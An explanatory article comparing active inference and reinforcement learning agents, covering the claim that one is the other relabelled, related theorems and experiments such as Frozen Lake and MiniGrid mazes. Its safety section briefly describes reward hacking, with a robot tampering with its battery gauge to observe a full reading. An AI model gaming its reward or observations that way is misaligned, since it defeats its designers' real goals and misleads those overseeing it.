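# Empirical comparisons of active inference agents and reinforcement learning agents

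## What the two kinds of agent are, and why some say they are the same

Active inference and reinforcement learning (RL) are two frameworks for building agents, which are programs or robots that observe and act on their surroundings and adjust what they do next. An RL agent learns to gain as much reward as possible over time, where reward is a number its designer assigns to events. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its world and selects the actions that minimise expected free energy (EFE). EFE is lower when the agent expects a plan to lead to outcomes it prefers or to provide new information.

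RL is much more widely used than active inference, which began in computational neuroscience with Karl Friston's free energy principle, a proposal about how living systems resist disorder. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021) surveys how engineers applied it to robot control, navigation and planning. Researchers have since run both kinds of agent on the same tasks, and *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes their scores as often comparable. Critics hold that active inference is RL with reward renamed as preference and an exploration bonus renamed as epistemic value. If they are right, these experiments compare two versions of one method.

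### The shared setting

Suppose a robot with a low battery stands in a hallway between two rooms. One room holds a charger, and the other has a door that jams shut behind anything that enters. The robot does not know which room is which, but a sign in the hallway points to the charger. At each step the robot can enter the left room, enter the right room, read the sign or wait.

The charger's location is a hidden state because it determines what will happen but the robot cannot see it directly. The robot's sensor readings are observations. The standard formal description of such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of the hidden states *s*, the actions *a*, the observations *o*, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the probability of each observation in each state. If the observations fully reveal the state,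 the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP).

Since the robot cannot see the state, it needs a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states given everything observed so far. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 on each room, and after reading the sign it puts 1 on one room and 0 on the other. Treating the belief itself as the state turns the POMDP into a belief MDP. Solving the belief MDP is the right approach in principle, but Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the exact computation wildly intractable, and practical agents approximate it. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) points out that both frameworks fit inside a POMDP. Any real difference between them must therefore come from the objective or from the method used to pursue it.

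### Reinforcement learning

An agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the reward the agent can expect from there on:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that could happen under the policy, and γ, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, and the agent does better by reaching it sooner.

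Model-free methods learn values or a policy directly from experience. Model-based methods first learn a world model, which predicts the results of an action, and then plan with it. Model-free learning can need very many interactions, which matters when each one adds wear to a real robot.

Either way, the agent has to try actions whose results it does not yet know. The crudest method is to act at random a small fraction of the time. A more directed method, often called curiosity, adds an exploration bonus to the reward that is large for actions the agent has rarely tried in a given state. Partial observability makes exploration harder. Many RL agents handle it with a recurrent neural network, which gives the policy a memory, but Murphy warns that such agents typically do not plan to gather information, because they do not explicitly represent their own uncertainty. A robot of this kind might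 learn to read the sign after many episodes without ever computing that doing so is useful.

A baseline is an agent that researchers compare a new one against, and these experiments often use the same few. Q-learning estimates the discounted reward that will follow each action in each state and, except when exploring, takes the action with the highest estimate. A deep Q-network does this with a neural network instead of a table. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) alongside a value estimate (the critic) that makes the policy's learning more stable. Bayesian model-based RL keeps a probability distribution over possible world models and updates it with each observation. DreamerV3 learns a world model from images and trains an actor and a critic on sequences that the model generates. BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", is a model-free variant of the deep Q-network designed to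 learn Atari games from little play. Careful experimenters repeat each comparison over several seeds, which are independent training runs with different random starting values. They also run ablations, which remove one component of an agent to show what it contributed.

### Active inference

An active inference agent starts from a generative model, *p*(*o*, *s*), which gives the joint probability of observations and hidden states. The ideal belief after an observation would be *p*(*s* | *o*), by Bayes' rule, but computing it is usually infeasible. The agent instead adjusts an approximate belief *q*(*s*) so as to minimise the variational free energy:

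$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\left[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)\right] = D_{KL}\left[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\right] - \ln p(o)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far one distribution is from another and equals zero when they are identical. Lowering *F* therefore moves *q*(*s*) towards the correct belief. The remaining term, −ln *p*(*o*), is the surprise of the observation, and *F* cannot fall below it. None of this is specific to active inference. As Lanillos and colleagues note, machine learning researchers call the negative of *F* the evidence lower bound, and an RL agent could form its beliefs in the same way.

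Nothing described so far gives the robot a reason to charge. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that an active inference system left alone would mostly make its surroundings more predictable. The original literature dealt with this through "fixed priors", beliefs that never update. An animal with a fixed belief that its body temperature is normal, for example, has to warm itself up when it gets cold because it cannot change the belief. Engineered agents use a preference distribution for the same purpose, written *p*(*o* | *C*), where *C* stands for the agent's preferences. It assigns high probability to the outcomes the agent "wants".

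The EFE of a plan π combines these preferences with the value of learning something:

$$G(\pi) = -\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\left[\ln p(o\mid C)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\left[D_{KL}\left[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\right]\right]\Big)$$

The distribution *q*(*o* | π) is the agent's prediction of what it will observe if it follows the plan. *q*(*s* | π) is its predicted belief about the hidden state before a new observation, and *q*(*s* | *o*, π) is its belief afterwards. The first term inside the brackets is the pragmatic value, the average log preference of the predicted outcomes. The second is the information gain, the amount by which the agent expects the observation to shift its belief. EFE is minus the sum of the two. When the agent is also unsure of its model's parameters, such as how slippery the floor is, EFE includes a second information gain of the same form for them.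 The score for a plan of several steps is the sum of the scores for each step.

Suppose the robot has a preference of 0.8 for charging, 0.19 for standing in the hallway and 0.01 for sitting behind a jammed door, and that it looks one step ahead. Information is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Learning where the charger is gives the robot 0.693 nats, the same amount as learning the result of a fair coin toss.

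| Next action | Pragmatic value | Information gain | EFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sign | −1.661 | 0.693 | 0.968 |
| Wait | −1.661 | 0 | 1.661 |
| Enter the left room | −2.414 | 0.693 | 1.721 |

The robot reads the sign. An RL agent that also looked only one step ahead, with the log preference as its reward, would have no reason to choose reading over waiting. If it planned two steps ahead over its beliefs, it would choose to read, because reading and then entering the right room earns a total reward of −1.884, while the best plan without the sign earns −3.321. A reward maximiser can therefore seek information too, as long as it represents its uncertainty and plans far enough ahead to use what it learns.

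### The strong and the weak relabelling claim

In its strong form, the relabelling claim is that any active inference agent is some RL agent, in the sense that for every generative model and preference distribution there is a reward function, and a way of forming beliefs, with which an RL agent would act identically. The weak form is that the active inference agents people build behave like RL agents with a curiosity bonus, whatever the theory permits. Experiments can provide evidence about the weak claim, but they cannot confirm or refute the strong one because it is mathematical.

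Much of the support for the strong form comes from researchers sympathetic to active inference. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, treat EFE as a negative value function and interpret active inference through RL algorithms. According to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), specifying the preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". Information gain is harder to treat as a reward, because a textbook reward depends on the state and the action, whereas information gain depends on what the agent already believes. The agent gains 0.693 nats the first time it reads the sign and nothing the second time, though the hallway has not changed. The strong form therefore needs rewards that depend on beliefs. A belief MDP allows such rewards, and part of the disagreement is over whether a method that uses them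 is still RL.

*Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019) raises a subtler objection. It grants that a reward can be read as a log preference and that the contrast is "in one sense" false, but insists that matching a distribution is different from maximising a reward. The formula supports this, because with exact beliefs it can be rearranged into the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes, $D_{KL}[q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,p(o\mid C)]$, plus a term for how noisy the observations are. Without noise, a plan certain to end in charging has an EFE of 0.223. A plan that gives the three outcomes chances of 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01 matches the preferences exactly, so it has an EFE of zero and is chosen. A plain maximiser of log preference would choose the certain charge. This difference separates active inference only from plain reward maximisation, since some variants of RL also reward the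 agent for keeping its behaviour varied.

The best evidence for the weak claim is how people set up their agents. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes the usual shortcut of setting the log preference equal to the reward, and notes that some active inference work has reused reward functions from RL environments this way. Preferences stated directly over observations are rarer, because they are hard to match when the observations are as high-dimensional as images. The training methods have also become more alike. *Distributional Active Inference* cites a 2024 method by Malekzadeh and Plataniotis that trains an actor and a critic on EFE, and aims at a model-free version of active inference. An active inference agent that shares its reward and training algorithm with an RL agent differs from it almost only in the information term.

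### Byrnes against, Leventov for

The best-known statement of the critics' case outside the journals is *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a 2023 post by Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety. Byrnes considers the free energy principle a tautology that nobody is obliged to use. He also objects to active inference as a way of thinking. His example is a lizard whose brain runs an RL algorithm, with a reward for warmth when the lizard is cold and for coolness when it is hot. One can redescribe the lizard as "predicting" a constant body temperature and acting to make the prediction come true, but Byrnes thinks this adds confusion and no benefit. He makes the same point with a thermostat whose spring is sticky, and with two thermostats that must both agree before the heater starts. He argues that it is easy to work out what happens in these cases by thinking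 about feedback controllers, and hard by thinking about predictions.

Two of Byrnes's arguments go beyond convenience. The first is that perception and action pose different learning problems. When a prediction fails, the agent observes the correct answer and can learn from the error. When an action turns out badly, the agent doesn't observe which action would have been better, so it needs trial and error, which is RL. The second argument, which Byrnes added in December 2024, is that an agent can want something without expecting it, or the reverse. This counts against fixed priors, which use one belief as both forecast and preference. It is a weaker objection to the EFE formula, which keeps the two separate. For example, the robot in the hallway gives charging a preference of 0.8 but predicts it with probability 0.5 if it enters the left room. However, the more cleanly an agent separates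 *p*(*o* | *C*) from its forecasts, the more *p*(*o* | *C*) looks like a reward function, so answering Byrnes this way strengthens the case for relabelling.

Roman Leventov, who writes on AI alignment, answered the post section by section in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He agrees that a system built as an RL agent can be worth studying as one, but argues that active inference is the more general theory, because RL can be derived from it as the limiting case in which observations carry no ambiguity, and the reverse derivation does not work. On that view, RL relabels a special case of active inference. He also values a vocabulary that does not presuppose an architecture, since nobody knows how the first very capable AI will work. In this vocabulary, goals are "just beliefs about the future". He answers the charge of tautology by separating the free energy principle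 from active inference, which adds beliefs about the future and a rule for acting on them. *The two conceptions of Active Inference*, also by Leventov, distinguishes the general theory of agency from an architecture that engineers can build. Only the architecture can be compared directly with RL and tested on a benchmark.

*Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* (2023) sets out Leventov's positive proposal. An active inference agent's intermediate goals are tentative predictions that it may drop at any step, so Leventov thinks it is a mistake to specify goals and hope the agent keeps them. He proposes that people instead align the AI's generative model with their own, starting with methods of reasoning, including ethical reasoning, then science, and then facts. Agents that share all of this should arrive at the same plans. A commenter objected that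 two clones of an agent, placed where there are resources for only one, would agree about everything and still have to compete. Leventov accepted the caveat. The EFE formula suggests a wider problem, because *p*(*o* | *C*) is a separate ingredient, and two robots with identical knowledge of the building could still prefer different rooms. The proposal works only if shared ethical reasoning also settles the agents' preferences, which is most of the problem that specifying goals was meant to solve.

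### What this means for safety

If the two kinds of agent differ only in name, the known failures of RL also apply to active inference. The most familiar is reward hacking, in which the agent maximises the reward as written but does something its designer never wanted. If the robot is rewarded for a full reading on its battery gauge, it may tamper with the gauge. Rewriting the reward as a preference for observing a full gauge doesn't prevent this, since tampering also produces the preferred observation. Filan raised a similar problem with Kulveit, suggesting that an agent that predicts a cup in its field of view could satisfy the prediction by looking at a picture of a cup.

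In the comments on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a defender of the principle concedes that it seems to add very little to RL, and that in a POMDP each kind of agent can be mapped onto the other, but he sees a possible gain in safety from replacing the reward with a distribution over both actions and outcomes. He proposes recording how people decide in some field, training an agent to reproduce that distribution, and then shifting the outcomes slightly in a better direction while holding the distribution of actions fixed, so that drastic measures stay as rare as they are among people. Byrnes doubts that this could work for capable systems, because most human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible to an observer, and an agent that invents anything has already left the recorded distribution. RL researchers can also train agents to match recorded behaviour,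 and Murphy lists imitation learning by divergence minimisation as a standard method. If the proposal did make agents safer, the gain would come from the distribution over actions, which either framework can use.

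## When the active inference objective can be rewritten as a reward

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) gives most of a proof of the strong relabelling claim, if RL may use rewards that depend on beliefs. The claim does not hold in general if rewards may depend only on states and actions.

### A reward on beliefs

The EFE of a plan is a sum over steps. To score one step, the agent needs only the action and the belief it predicts it will hold at that point, and the same two things determine the belief it predicts for the next step. An MDP requires nothing more than this, so EFE defines a belief MDP. Wei writes its reward as

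$$R_{EFE}(b,a) = \mathbb{E}_{p(o'\mid b,a)}\left[\ln p(o'\mid C)\right] + IG(b,a)$$

where *b* is the belief, *a* the action, *o*′ the next observation and *IG* the information gain. This is the EFE of a single step with its sign reversed. Wei then proves that a policy mapping beliefs to actions, which may change with the number of steps left, achieves the same EFE as the best sequence of actions. An RL algorithm that accepts *b* as its state can therefore pursue the active inference objective directly.

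A reward on states and actions cannot reproduce information gain. Its expected value, $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$, is linear in the belief, so if it is zero when the robot is certain of either room, it is also zero at even odds. The sign in the hallway gives the robot no information when it is certain of either room, but 0.693 nats at even odds. Wei proves more generally that the EFE reward is concave in the belief, meaning that it lies on or above the straight line joining its values at any two beliefs.

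In the hallway, one can avoid this by adding a flag to the state that records whether the robot has read the sign, and giving a reward of 0.693 for a reading only while the flag is off. In a larger problem, the flag would have to record everything relevant that the agent has observed, which is what a belief summarizes. RL researchers call problems with rewards on beliefs ρ-POMDPs, which Araya and colleagues described in 2010. They suit tasks such as surveying an area, where the goal is to reduce uncertainty. Anyone who counts solving a ρ-POMDP as RL has to accept the strong relabelling claim for agents of this kind.

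The usual reward in a ρ-POMDP still differs from information gain, because the agent is rewarded for being certain rather than for becoming certain. Suppose the hallway had a button that reshuffled the two rooms. Under the ρ-POMDP reward, a robot that already knew where the charger was would lose 0.693 by pressing the button and only regain it by reading the sign. If it were rewarded for information gain, it could press the button, read the sign and collect another 0.693 nats. Wei warns that the concave EFE reward can distract an agent from its task in this way unless the preferences are strong enough to prevent it.

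### Planning without expecting to learn

The belief MDP that EFE defines also differs from the ordinary one in how beliefs change. In the ordinary version, the agent expects each observation to shift its belief and plans a response to each possible one, which control engineers call closed-loop planning. Standard EFE planning is open-loop, meaning the agent predicts its future beliefs from the transition probabilities alone, as if future observations would not change them. When an observation arrives, the agent updates its belief and plans again.

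An open-loop reward maximiser that looked two steps ahead in the hallway would rate reading the sign and waiting equally, with a best total of −3.321 after either, because it does not account for learning from the sign which room to enter. Information gain breaks the tie and sends the robot to the sign, where a closed-loop reward maximiser would have gone anyway to charge. Open-loop planning also counts the same information twice. The predicted belief stays at even odds after the first reading, so a plan to read the sign at both steps scores 1.386 nats of information gain, although the second reading will add no information.

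Wei's main theorem gives an upper limit on how much reward each open-loop agent loses compared with the Bayes-optimal policy, the closed-loop policy that earns the most reward on average. The limit is smaller for the EFE agent than for the open-loop reward maximiser. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, however, the part of the limit that comes from ignoring information falls only from 9,900 units to 9,800. A smaller upper limit also does not prove a smaller loss. The theorem further assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats of information, more than an agent gets from learning which of seven equally likely things is true and much more than it gets from the sign in the hallway. The result explains why an information bonus can help a short-sighted planner, but it is weak evidence that EFE agents earn more reward.

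In 2021, Friston and colleagues introduced sophisticated inference, a closed-loop version of active inference in which agents plan with the beliefs they would hold after each possible observation. As Wei points out, the pragmatic part of the objective then already matches the Bayes-optimal objective, so information gain no longer compensates for a shortfall in it and is instead a second goal alongside the reward.

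### When minimising EFE maximises reward

A softmax rule generalises the usual shortcut of setting the log preference equal to the reward:

$$p(s\mid C) \propto \exp\left(\beta R(s)\right)$$

β controls how sharply the agent prefers the better states. As it grows, all the probability moves to the states with the highest reward. Physicists call this the zero-temperature limit, because β acts as an inverse temperature. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, prove that in this limit any action sequence that minimises EFE also maximises expected reward among action sequences. Their proof also requires that the agent know the transition probabilities and that its beliefs about the hidden state be exact.

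The planning horizon adds a further restriction, because the best sequence of actions fixed in advance can be worse than a policy that reacts to events. Backward induction finds the best policy by working out the best last action for every state the agent might be in, then the best second-to-last action, and so on back to the present. Standard active inference scores whole sequences. It rates a first action by summing the exponentiated scores of every sequence that begins with it, including those whose later steps the agent would have no reason to take. Da Costa and colleagues show that this scheme is guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent plans one step ahead. In the zero-temperature limit, sophisticated inference coincides with backward induction, so it maximises reward over any finite horizon. However, its published implementation approximates the agent's beliefs, so the guarantee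 holds only as far as the approximation is accurate.

Even when all the conditions hold, an EFE agent still differs from a plain reward maximiser, but only in how it chooses among plans that earn the same maximum reward. The reward maximiser has no reason to prefer any of them, while the EFE agent picks the one that leaves its future states most varied. In a POMDP, the EFE agent also favours observations that give more information about the state.

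### A dial and a useless fact

When β is finite, the two kinds of agent can differ in ways that reduce the reward earned. The two examples below are calculated from the formulas above and do not come from the literature.

Suppose a dial sets the probability *p* of outcome A, which has a reward of 1. Otherwise outcome B occurs, with a reward of 0, and the agent sees which one it got. A reward maximiser sets *p* to 1. With β equal to 1, the softmax rule gives A a preference of e/(e + 1), or 0.731. Nothing is hidden, so only the divergence term of EFE remains:

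$$G(p) = p\ln\frac{p}{0.731} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.269}$$

This is zero at *p* = 0.731 and 0.313 nats at *p* = 1. The EFE agent therefore chooses 0.731 and gives up more than a quarter of the available reward. An RL agent would choose the same setting if it received a bonus equal to the entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is.

Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin in another building, and the agent can give up some reward to learn the result. The result doesn't matter to any decision the agent will make. A Bayes-optimal reward maximiser would give up nothing, because it values information only if the information might improve a decision. With β equal to 1, an EFE agent would give up as much as 0.693 units of reward, because the result carries 0.693 nats of information. An RL agent with an information bonus of the same size would give up the same amount.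 If we saw an agent make this trade, we could infer that it values information for its own sake, but not which framework its designers used.

Scaling up the rewards, which is the same as raising β, closes both gaps:

| β | Dial setting the EFE agent chooses | EFE of setting *p* = 1, in nats | Most it pays for the coin, in units of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.347 |
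| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.069 |

As β increases, the gap between the two agents' dial settings shrinks exponentially, but the reward the EFE agent would give up to learn a fact it cannot use falls only in proportion to 1/β. This agrees with Wei's general result that multiplying the rewards by a factor is equivalent to dividing the weight on information gain by the same factor. At β = 10, the EFE agent's dial setting would be indistinguishable from a reward maximiser's in any practical experiment, yet the agent would still give up 7% of the reward for A to learn the useless fact.

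### Four versions of expected free energy

The penalty also depends on which definition of EFE the agent uses. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues) collects four definitions from the literature. In the table, H is entropy, and ambiguity is the average entropy of the observations once the state is known.

| Version | Quantity the agent minimises |
|---|---|
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | $D_{KL}[q(s\mid\pi)\parallel p(s\mid C)] + \mathbb{E}\left[H[p(o\mid s)]\right]$ |
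| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | $D_{KL}[q(o\mid\pi)\parallel p(o\mid C)] + \mathbb{E}\left[H[p(o\mid s)]\right]$ |
| Information gain and pragmatic value | $-IG - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln p(o\mid C)\right]$ |
| Entropy and expected energy | $-H[q(s\mid\pi)] - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln p(o,s\mid C)\right]$ |

Champion and colleagues show that all four versions follow from risk over observations plus ambiguity if some distribution over states would produce the preferred observations through the agent's sensors. Many preferences don't meet this condition. For example, if a battery gauge is wrong 10% of the time, no distribution over battery levels makes it read "full" 99% of the time, so a designer can't give that reading a preference of 0.99. They add that nobody has yet rigorously justified starting from risk over observations plus ambiguity. Risk over states does have a justification, but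 only two of the four versions follow from it.

Two agents that both minimise EFE can disagree about useless information as much as an EFE agent and a reward maximiser do. In the coin example, suppose the screen stays blank unless the agent pays. An agent with preferences over observations that likes "blank", "heads" and "tails" equally pays up to 0.693. An agent with preferences over states that does not care how the coin landed pays nothing, because risk and ambiguity are the same whether it pays or not. Replacing the blank screen with a random "heads" or "tails" is a small change, but it removes the disagreement. Not paying then leads to an ambiguous observation, so both agents pay up to 0.693.

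### The paraglider

Some supporters of active inference argue that it contains expected utility theory, the standard account of choice in economics, as a special case. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, replies that economists usually model agents as maximising a utility function of reward rather than reward itself. If that function is concave, so that each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the one before, the agent avoids risk.

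In Kuhn's example, a paraglider chooses between two mountains. The path up the first succeeds with probability 0.6 and leads to a flight worth 1. The path up the second succeeds with probability 0.4 and leads to a flight worth 1.5. Failure on either path ends in a chasm, which is worth nothing. An EFE agent is indifferent between the two mountains, while an agent with a concave utility function picks the safer one.

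The arithmetic is correct. Both choices have an expected reward of 0.6 and an outcome entropy of 0.673 nats, so their EFE is equal at any β. But Kuhn gives the concave utility function to only one of the agents. If both agents use the square root of the reward as their utility, the first mountain has an expected utility of 0.6 and the second 0.490, so the EFE agent also picks the first, which is safer. Kuhn accepts that the agents would agree if they shared a utility function, but doubts that a theory grounded in physics can allow each agent to have its own. This doubt matters little for an engineered agent, because its designer specifies the preferences.

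Kuhn's point about the T-maze is more relevant to experiments. The T-maze is a fork with a reward in one arm, a penalty in the other and a cue elsewhere that reveals which is which. Sajid and colleagues wrote in 2022 that an expected utility agent would be indifferent between visiting the cue and staying put. Kuhn answers that gambling on an arm, with payoffs of 1 and −1, is worth 0 on average, while visiting the cue and then taking the reward is worth 1. As with the sign in the hallway, the agent is indifferent only if its planner ignores what it will learn, which is a fault in the planner rather than the objective.

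Kuhn also reaches the active inference objective from economics, starting with an expected utility agent whose deliberation can move its predictions only a limited number of nats away from a default. In an MDP, this agent behaves like an EFE agent with matching preferences. In a POMDP, the two objectives differ by the ambiguity term, so the economic agent does not avoid observations merely because they are noisy.

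### EFE planning as inference, tested on mazes

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, recast planning as the minimisation of a variational free energy, the quantity that active inference agents already minimise to form beliefs. They add "epistemic priors" to the generative model, which are extra factors that favour varied future states, unambiguous observations and observations from which the agent can learn about its model. The resulting free energy is the EFE plus a penalty for moving beliefs away from the model's predictions. They acknowledge that they chose these priors to make the EFE appear, so the derivation gives a new way to compute plans but no independent reason to minimise EFE. They also describe the preference distribution as proportional to an exponentiated reward, which is the softmax rule again.

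They tested the method on three tasks. In their T-maze, moves are deterministic. In the Reactivity Maze, the agent can take a safe outcome worth 0.33 or try for a goal worth 1, and a cue reveals where the goal is. Leaving the cue puts the agent in a random place, so its best next move depends on where it lands. In MiniGrid DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the 3 × 3 squares around it. One comparison planner has no epistemic priors but corrects for optimism, the tendency of this kind of inference to treat chance events as if they will turn out in the agent's favor. The table gives the share of episodes in which each planner reached the goal.

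| Planner | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| With epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| No epistemic priors, corrected for optimism | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| No epistemic priors, no correction | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | not run |
| Standard EFE planning | 100% | 61% | not run |

The Reactivity Maze results are what one would expect from Da Costa and colleagues' theorems. Standard EFE planning scores fixed action sequences, and no fixed sequence works well from a random starting place. It therefore undervalued the cue, visiting it in only 66% of episodes, while sophisticated inference visited it every time. Neither method ran on DoorKey, which has too many states and observations for the available software to list, as it must.

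On DoorKey, the epistemic priors made no difference to the success rate. The agent took 30.7 steps on average with them and 27.3 without. Nuijten and colleagues explain that the key and door come into view as the agent moves around, so it doesn't need to make a separate trip for information.

All four competing methods in these tests are planners that start with a model of the task. None is an RL agent that learns from reward or a Bayes-optimal reward maximiser. In both mazes the cue reveals which action is best, so a reward maximiser that took into account what it would learn would also visit the cue. Nuijten and colleagues conclude that epistemic priors are necessary for reliable information-seeking, but their results support this only for planners that don't take future learning into account.

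### What is left to test

Experiments cannot separate the frameworks as such, but they can compare agents whose reward, β and planning method are known. The theorems leave several kinds of behaviour to measure:

- How much reward an agent gives up for information that cannot improve its decisions. The theory gives the price in nats, but not how large that price is next to the rewards and dangers of a real task.
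- Whether an agent spreads its outcomes when one of them is clearly best. This depends on the β that designers actually use. Nuijten and colleagues used the equivalent of 2 in their T-maze, which is low enough for the effect to show.
- Which plan an agent picks when several earn the same reward, and whether it avoids noisy observations that cost it nothing.
- How an agent behaves while it is still learning its model, or when the model is wrong. The reward-maximisation proofs assume known transition probabilities and exact beliefs, so they do not predict how fast an agent learns, when it stops exploring or how it copes if its surroundings change.

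## Frozen Lake: agents whose goal moves or whose reward is removed

In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston compared active inference and RL agents in Frozen Lake, a small grid game. In one version the goal moves without warning, and in others there is no reward. The active inference agent coped with the moving goal far better than the RL agents, but mostly because the researchers had given it a model in which the goal could move.

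### The lake and the agents

Frozen Lake comes from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments for RL. Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston used a 3×3 grid, numbered 1 to 9 from the top left. The agent starts on square 1 and has 15 moves to reach a Frisbee. The Frisbee is on either square 6 or square 8, and the other square is a hole. Both squares are three moves from the start, and entering either one ends the episode. The agent scores 100 for reaching the Frisbee and 0 otherwise. No cue shows which square holds the Frisbee, so the agent can find out only by entering one of them.

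The active inference agent's model specifies in advance how moves work and that one of squares 6 and 8 holds the Frisbee and the other holds the hole. Only the layout is uncertain, and each of the two possible layouts starts with a probability of 0.5. The model therefore has 18 hidden states, nine positions in each of two layouts. The agent's log preference is 4 for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole, so its preference distribution makes the Frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as the hole. The agent carries its belief about the layout from one episode to the next. A second version of this agent has the same prior knowledge but no preferences.

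The Q-learning agents start with no information about the grid and learn only from the score. One makes a random move 10% of the time throughout, while the other starts with only random moves and gradually stops making them.

The Bayesian model-based RL agent has the same model of movement as the active inference agent, and it also holds beliefs about where the reward is. It counts the evidence for and against a reward in each place, but does not represent the two layouts. To choose a move, it draws 50 possible worlds from its beliefs, calculates the value of each action in each world, and averages the results. Its designers call this Thompson sampling, but that method usually acts on a single random draw, so the agent occasionally tries an action that looks worse on average. Averaging 50 draws removes most of this randomness, so this agent probably explores less than an ordinary Thompson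 sampler would.

### A goal that stays and a goal that moves

Each agent played 200 runs of 500 episodes. In the fixed version, the Frisbee stayed on square 6. In the moving version, the Frisbee and the hole swapped places at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451. The average score equals the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the Frisbee.

| Agent | Fixed goal | Moving goal |
|---|---|---|
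| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Bayesian RL | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, random moves fading to none | 80.44 | 65.13 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

With a fixed goal, the active inference and Bayesian RL agents both learned the task in fewer than ten episodes, and the difference between their scores was within the margin of error. With a moving goal, every agent pursuing the Frisbee went to the wrong square after the first swap. The active inference agent recovered after one episode, while the RL agents did badly for about 40 episodes. The Bayesian RL agent took longer to recover with each later swap. An agent that learned to go to square 6 and kept going there would have scored 48.

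The active inference agent performed almost as well as possible. Without warning of the swaps, even an ideal agent has an even chance of choosing the wrong square in the first episode and then fails once after each swap. It would average 5.5 failures in 500 episodes, or a score of 98.9. With a fixed goal, it would average 99.9.

### Where the advantage comes from

When the goal is fixed, active inference's lead over Q-learning comes almost entirely from having a model and beliefs. The better Q-learning agent trails active inference by 2.09 points, while the Bayesian RL agent, which also has a model and beliefs, trails by only 0.12. When the goal moves, the Bayesian RL agent does no better than Q-learning because its model and beliefs are wrong for this task.

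Suppose the Bayesian RL agent has found the Frisbee on square 6 in 20 episodes. If its counts started at 1, it now has a count of 21 for a reward there and 1 against. After the swap, it would need 20 failures to bring its estimate back to 0.5, and after 200 successes it would need 200. This is sound reasoning if rewards never move. The active inference agent instead believes that one of two layouts holds, so it can identify the layout from a single fall into the hole. An RL agent could have the same belief if its designers included the layout as a hidden state. Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston accept that a Bayesian RL agent with further design choices might perform similarly, and they leave the comparison with more sophisticated RL agents open.

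Information gain had little to do with the quick recovery. After a swap, the agent is still confident of the old layout, so it expects to learn almost nothing by going to the Frisbee's old square. It goes there to get the Frisbee, and corrects its belief when the Frisbee isn't there. Information gain could matter in the first episode, when the log preferences of 4 for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole average to zero and the agent might otherwise have no reason to enter either square. But a reward of 100 for the Frisbee and 0 for the hole would also give an agent enough reason to try one.

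A further experiment with a fixed goal supports this reading. The researchers varied the rewards and gave the active inference agent matching preferences. With rewards of 100 for the Frisbee and −100 for the hole, the Bayesian RL agent reached the Frisbee in 99.77% of episodes and the active inference agent in 99.52%, both in about three moves. The researchers describe this as an implicit equivalence between the two methods, much as the theorems on reward maximisation would suggest. When they penalised the hole but gave the Frisbee no value, all the agents avoided both squares until time ran out. The researchers translated the penalty into a log preference of −ln 5. If a square was equally likely to hold the hole or the Frisbee, entering it would carry an expected penalty of 0.805 nats for a single step, slightly more than the 0.693 nats of information the active inference agent would gain.

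Marković, Stojić and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits*, ran a better-controlled test. A multi-armed bandit is a choice among slot machines, or "arms", with unknown odds. Here, one arm paid out with a probability between 0.55 and 0.7, depending on the experiment, and the others with a probability of 0.5. Every agent updated its beliefs by the same rule, including its allowance for the best arm changing, so they differed only in how they chose an arm. Active inference did substantially better than two leading bandit algorithms when the best arm could change, but was inefficient in the long run when it could not. Minimising EFE can therefore help in a changing environment even when all the agents hold equally good beliefs, although the Frozen Lake results do not show this.

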